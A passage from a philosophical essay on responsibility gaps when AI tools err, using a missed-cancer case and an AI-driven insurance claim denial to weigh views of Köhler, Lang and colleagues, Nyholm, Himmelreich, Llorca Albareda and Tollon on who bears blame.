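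| Deployer | Test it on local patients, choose a threshold, and decide what happens when a doctor disagrees with it | Check a sample of denials against the policy, give reviewers enough time, and correct similar denials when one turns out to be wrong |
| Reviewer | Form a view of the scan, and weigh a mistaken "benign" against a needless biopsy | Open the file and judge whether the policy covers the claim |

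In the cancer case, the developer would be responsible if it knew that the software missed this type of tumour and didn't say so. The hospital would be responsible if it used the software on patients it wasn't meant for. In Lang and colleagues' account, neither happened, and the radiologist deferred because he knew the software was right more often than he was. They give little weight to the objection that he deferred too quickly, because he knew this and had no way to find out why the software disagreed with him.

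But he had to decide whether to recommend a biopsy, and that depends on how harmful each mistake would be as well as on who is more likely to be right. Suppose that when he suspects cancer and the software labels the scan benign, the software is right 80 per cent of the time. The patient then has a 20 per cent chance of cancer. If a missed cancer does 100 units of harm and a needless biopsy does 20, as before, the expected harm is 0.2 × 100 = 20 without a biopsy and 0.8 × 20 = 16 with one. The radiologist should accept that the patient probably doesn't have cancer and still recommend the biopsy. If he doesn't recommend it, he is at least partly responsible for what follows, and so is the hospital if it told him simply to go along with the software.

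If the software is right 90 per cent of the time in such disagreements, the figures become 10 without a biopsy and 18 with one, and he does nothing wrong by deferring. If the hospital and the developer took proper care too, Köhler would presumably call the patient's death an accident, although he might hesitate because the harm was so serious.

The denied claim is harder to see as an accident. The program had learned the staff's old mistake and would repeat it whenever someone claimed for the same operation, so anyone who compared a few dozen denials with the policy would probably have noticed. The insurer should have checked, the developer should have told the insurer what the score meant, and the reviewer should have opened the file. But if the insurer gave him a few seconds for each claim, as the plaintiffs say Cigna did with its doctors, he couldn't have reviewed it properly, and most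 of the responsibility belongs to whoever set his workload.

The denial might also have required several small failures together. A careful reviewer would have caught the program's mistake, and quick reviews might have done little harm if the program had really predicted coverage. The people who collected the old files, trained the program and set the reviewers' schedule may never have met, and each may have been only slightly careless. Philosophers call this the *problem of many hands*, in which many people contribute to a harm that none of them alone intended or fully controlled.

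Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that AI's responsibility gap reduces either to the problem of many hands or to the question of whether a collective can be responsible, depending on how we think of AI's agency. *Uncovering the Gap* (Llorca Albareda, 2024), a short earlier version, explains that if AI is a responsible moral agent, we should understand it as a responsible collective. If it is a moral agent without responsibility, or not a moral agent at all, the problem of many hands remains.

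That seems right about the denied claim. Whatever is puzzling about it doesn't come from the program being an agent, and much of it would be familiar to anyone who has investigated a rail crash. The problem is old but still has to be solved, and the insurer can make that easier by naming in advance one person who must check the training data and another who must check the denials. If companies can be moral agents, the insurer may be responsible for the whole arrangement even if each employee's failure was trivial. Llorca Albareda adds that AI brings some new things to be responsible for, such as large collections of data and the criteria used in training, which is where the mistake in the denied claim began.

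### Taking responsibility for a black box

Some support for the gap argument doesn't depend on agency. Lang and colleagues focus mainly on "black box" systems, which even their programmers can't interpret. They think this opacity creates gaps because nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. Doctors should normally anticipate mistakes, explain their diagnoses, answer for the harm they cause and stop the same mistake from happening again. If nobody can tell why the software called a tumour benign, it is unclear whether anyone can do these things.

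Nyholm helped to write this, but in his earlier paper he saw little room for responsibility gaps as long as people supervise the machine. He used collaboration there to explain why the human is responsible, whereas here he and his co-authors say that because the radiologist and the software collaborated, the radiologist should not bear all the blame. In Adult/Child the adult seems to bear all of it, but he chose to rob a bank, while the radiologist was trying to make the best use of a good tool.

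Their solution is for people to take responsibility voluntarily and share it. Doctors and hospitals should take responsibility for explaining decisions to patients and answering for past harm, and developers and their companies for anticipating and correcting mistakes. In practice, the radiologist would say that he relied on technology that rarely makes mistakes, that this caused grave harm, and that he is sorry to have failed the patient. The hospital might help with the family's costs, and the company would use the case to improve the software.

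Lang and colleagues argue that none of these people is to blame, but that it would still be wrong of them to refuse. They borrow this idea from Shlomo Cohen, who describes situations in which a person's only options are to do something admirable that goes beyond duty or something wrong but blameless. Refusing would be wrong here because everyone involved chose a black box knowing that they wouldn't understand its mistakes.

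This is a humane proposal, and a family would surely rather hear from the radiologist than get a letter about the software's accuracy. But much of it seems to be ordinary duty. A company that sells detectors should study the cancers they miss, just as a trainer should find out why his dogs bite. Lang and colleagues also seem too pessimistic about how much opacity prevents. They think developers can't explicitly instruct a black box to stop misdiagnosing similar patients. But even without knowing why the software went wrong, developers can add the missed scan and others like it to the training data, and the hospital can lower the threshold for flagging a scan or send scans of that kind to a second doctor.

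Lang and colleagues mention Alex London's observation that doctors also routinely prescribe drugs without knowing how they work. A doctor can still find out how often a drug helps and harms people, and she is responsible for using that information. Lang and colleagues reply that comparing AI to drugs in this way takes current medical practice for granted when it may not be good enough. That is possible, but then a doctor who prescribes such a drug has the same problem even when no AI is involved.

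### Choosing a concept of responsibility

Köhler calls the remaining cases accidents, while Lang and colleagues call them gaps, although they could agree on everything the radiologist knew and did. *Responsible AI Through Conceptual Engineering*, which Köhler wrote with Himmelreich, treats disagreements like this as partly about which concept of responsibility to use. On a strong concept of control, a person controls a system only to the extent that it responds to their plans and actions. There will be gaps if responsibility requires such control, but there may be none if supervision is enough.

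To help choose between concepts of responsibility, Himmelreich and Köhler list six uses for such a concept. We use it to evaluate people's conduct, settle who must explain and justify what happened, teach moral norms, decide what people deserve, give them incentives, and determine who pays for damage. They conclude that a concept based on supervision, like Nyholm's, serves most of these purposes at least as well as one based on strong control. For instance, parents have to answer for what a small child does even when they couldn't have prevented it. If a neighbour's tree falls on a car in a storm, the neighbour may have to pay although there was nothing he should have done differently.

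What people deserve is the hardest case for this approach. Himmelreich and Köhler imagine a machine with a button that does nothing except create a small chance of killing someone. A person who presses the button and kills a stranger lacked strong control over the result but still seems to deserve punishment. But she had no good reason to press it, whereas the radiologist used his software because it saves lives, so the example doesn't show that he deserves punishment too.

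One might also suspect them of closing the responsibility gap by definition, since they count it in favour of a concept that it leaves no gaps. A concept could meet that test by making somebody responsible for every harm, including people who did nothing wrong. They reply that a concept of responsibility also has other purposes, one of which is to track what people deserve, and a concept that assigned blame unfairly would serve that purpose badly.

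Perhaps we shouldn't expect one person to be responsible in all six ways. After the missed cancer, the radiologist can explain to the family what he saw and why he didn't recommend a biopsy. The company may be the one that most needs an incentive to improve the software, and perhaps the hospital should pay. None of this requires anyone to deserve punishment. If the family wants somebody to suffer for the death, they may not get that, as often happens when a careful surgeon loses a patient.

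### Agency as a judgement about responsibility

So far we have asked whether a system is an agent and then what follows for responsibility. Tollon, in *Artificial Systems*, thinks this approach misunderstands agency. In his view, we ascribe agency rather than discover it in the world, and when we ascribe it, we are interested in whether the agent is responsible for its actions. He would therefore stop searching for metaphysical criteria and ask how these systems should fit into our lives and institutions.

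If he is right, calling the detector an agent is already a judgement about responsibility. The gap argument's claim that a machine is an agent but not responsible would then be odd. His view also explains why people argue fiercely over whether an algorithm "denied" a claim, even though they agree about what the program computed.

But the view seems open to a charge of circularity. Suppose a hospital says that the radiologist is responsible for a missed cancer because the software isn't an agent. If the software isn't an agent only because it isn't responsible for what it does, we have learned nothing about whether the radiologist is responsible. Tollon could avoid the circle by saying that judgements about agency and responsibility both rest on practical reasons, for example that apologies and penalties can change what hospitals do but have no effect on software. These are good reasons, but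 they would support the same conclusion about responsibility without any mention of agency.

Dogs are a further problem for Tollon, because a dog that takes the roast off the table is acting, but we don't hold it morally responsible. Tollon would have to say either that the dog isn't an agent or that it is responsible in some very thin sense. Köhler's conditions avoid both problems because they don't include responsibility, so we can apply them to a detector without first deciding whom to blame.

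### Whom people blame

When a person and a machine share a task, both can fail at once. Suppose a car on autopilot fails to brake for a pedestrian while the woman supervising it is looking at her phone, and the pedestrian dies. Some onlookers might blame her, and others might blame the car or its manufacturer.

Blaming her would fit Nyholm's judgement that the supervising human is responsible in Driver. But even if most onlookers blamed her, that wouldn't show that the judgement is correct, because people can be wrong about who deserves blame. Onlookers who blamed the car might not regard it as a moral agent either, since they might blame it as a way of blaming its maker.

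Suppose a jury must judge two radiologists who each missed the same kind of brain bleed. One worked without AI. The other used software that marked the bleed, but he still reported the scan as clear. The jurors might well be harder on the second radiologist because he rejected a warning.

On Köhler's account they would have some justification, because someone who ignores a warning from a reliable instrument is usually less careful than someone who never got one. Whether that is true of this radiologist depends on how often the software raises false alarms. The radiologist Lang and colleagues describe is harder to judge, because he suspected cancer and then deferred to the software. Jurors might be lenient with him because his final decision matched the software's result, or harsher because he had been right about the tumour and didn't act on it.
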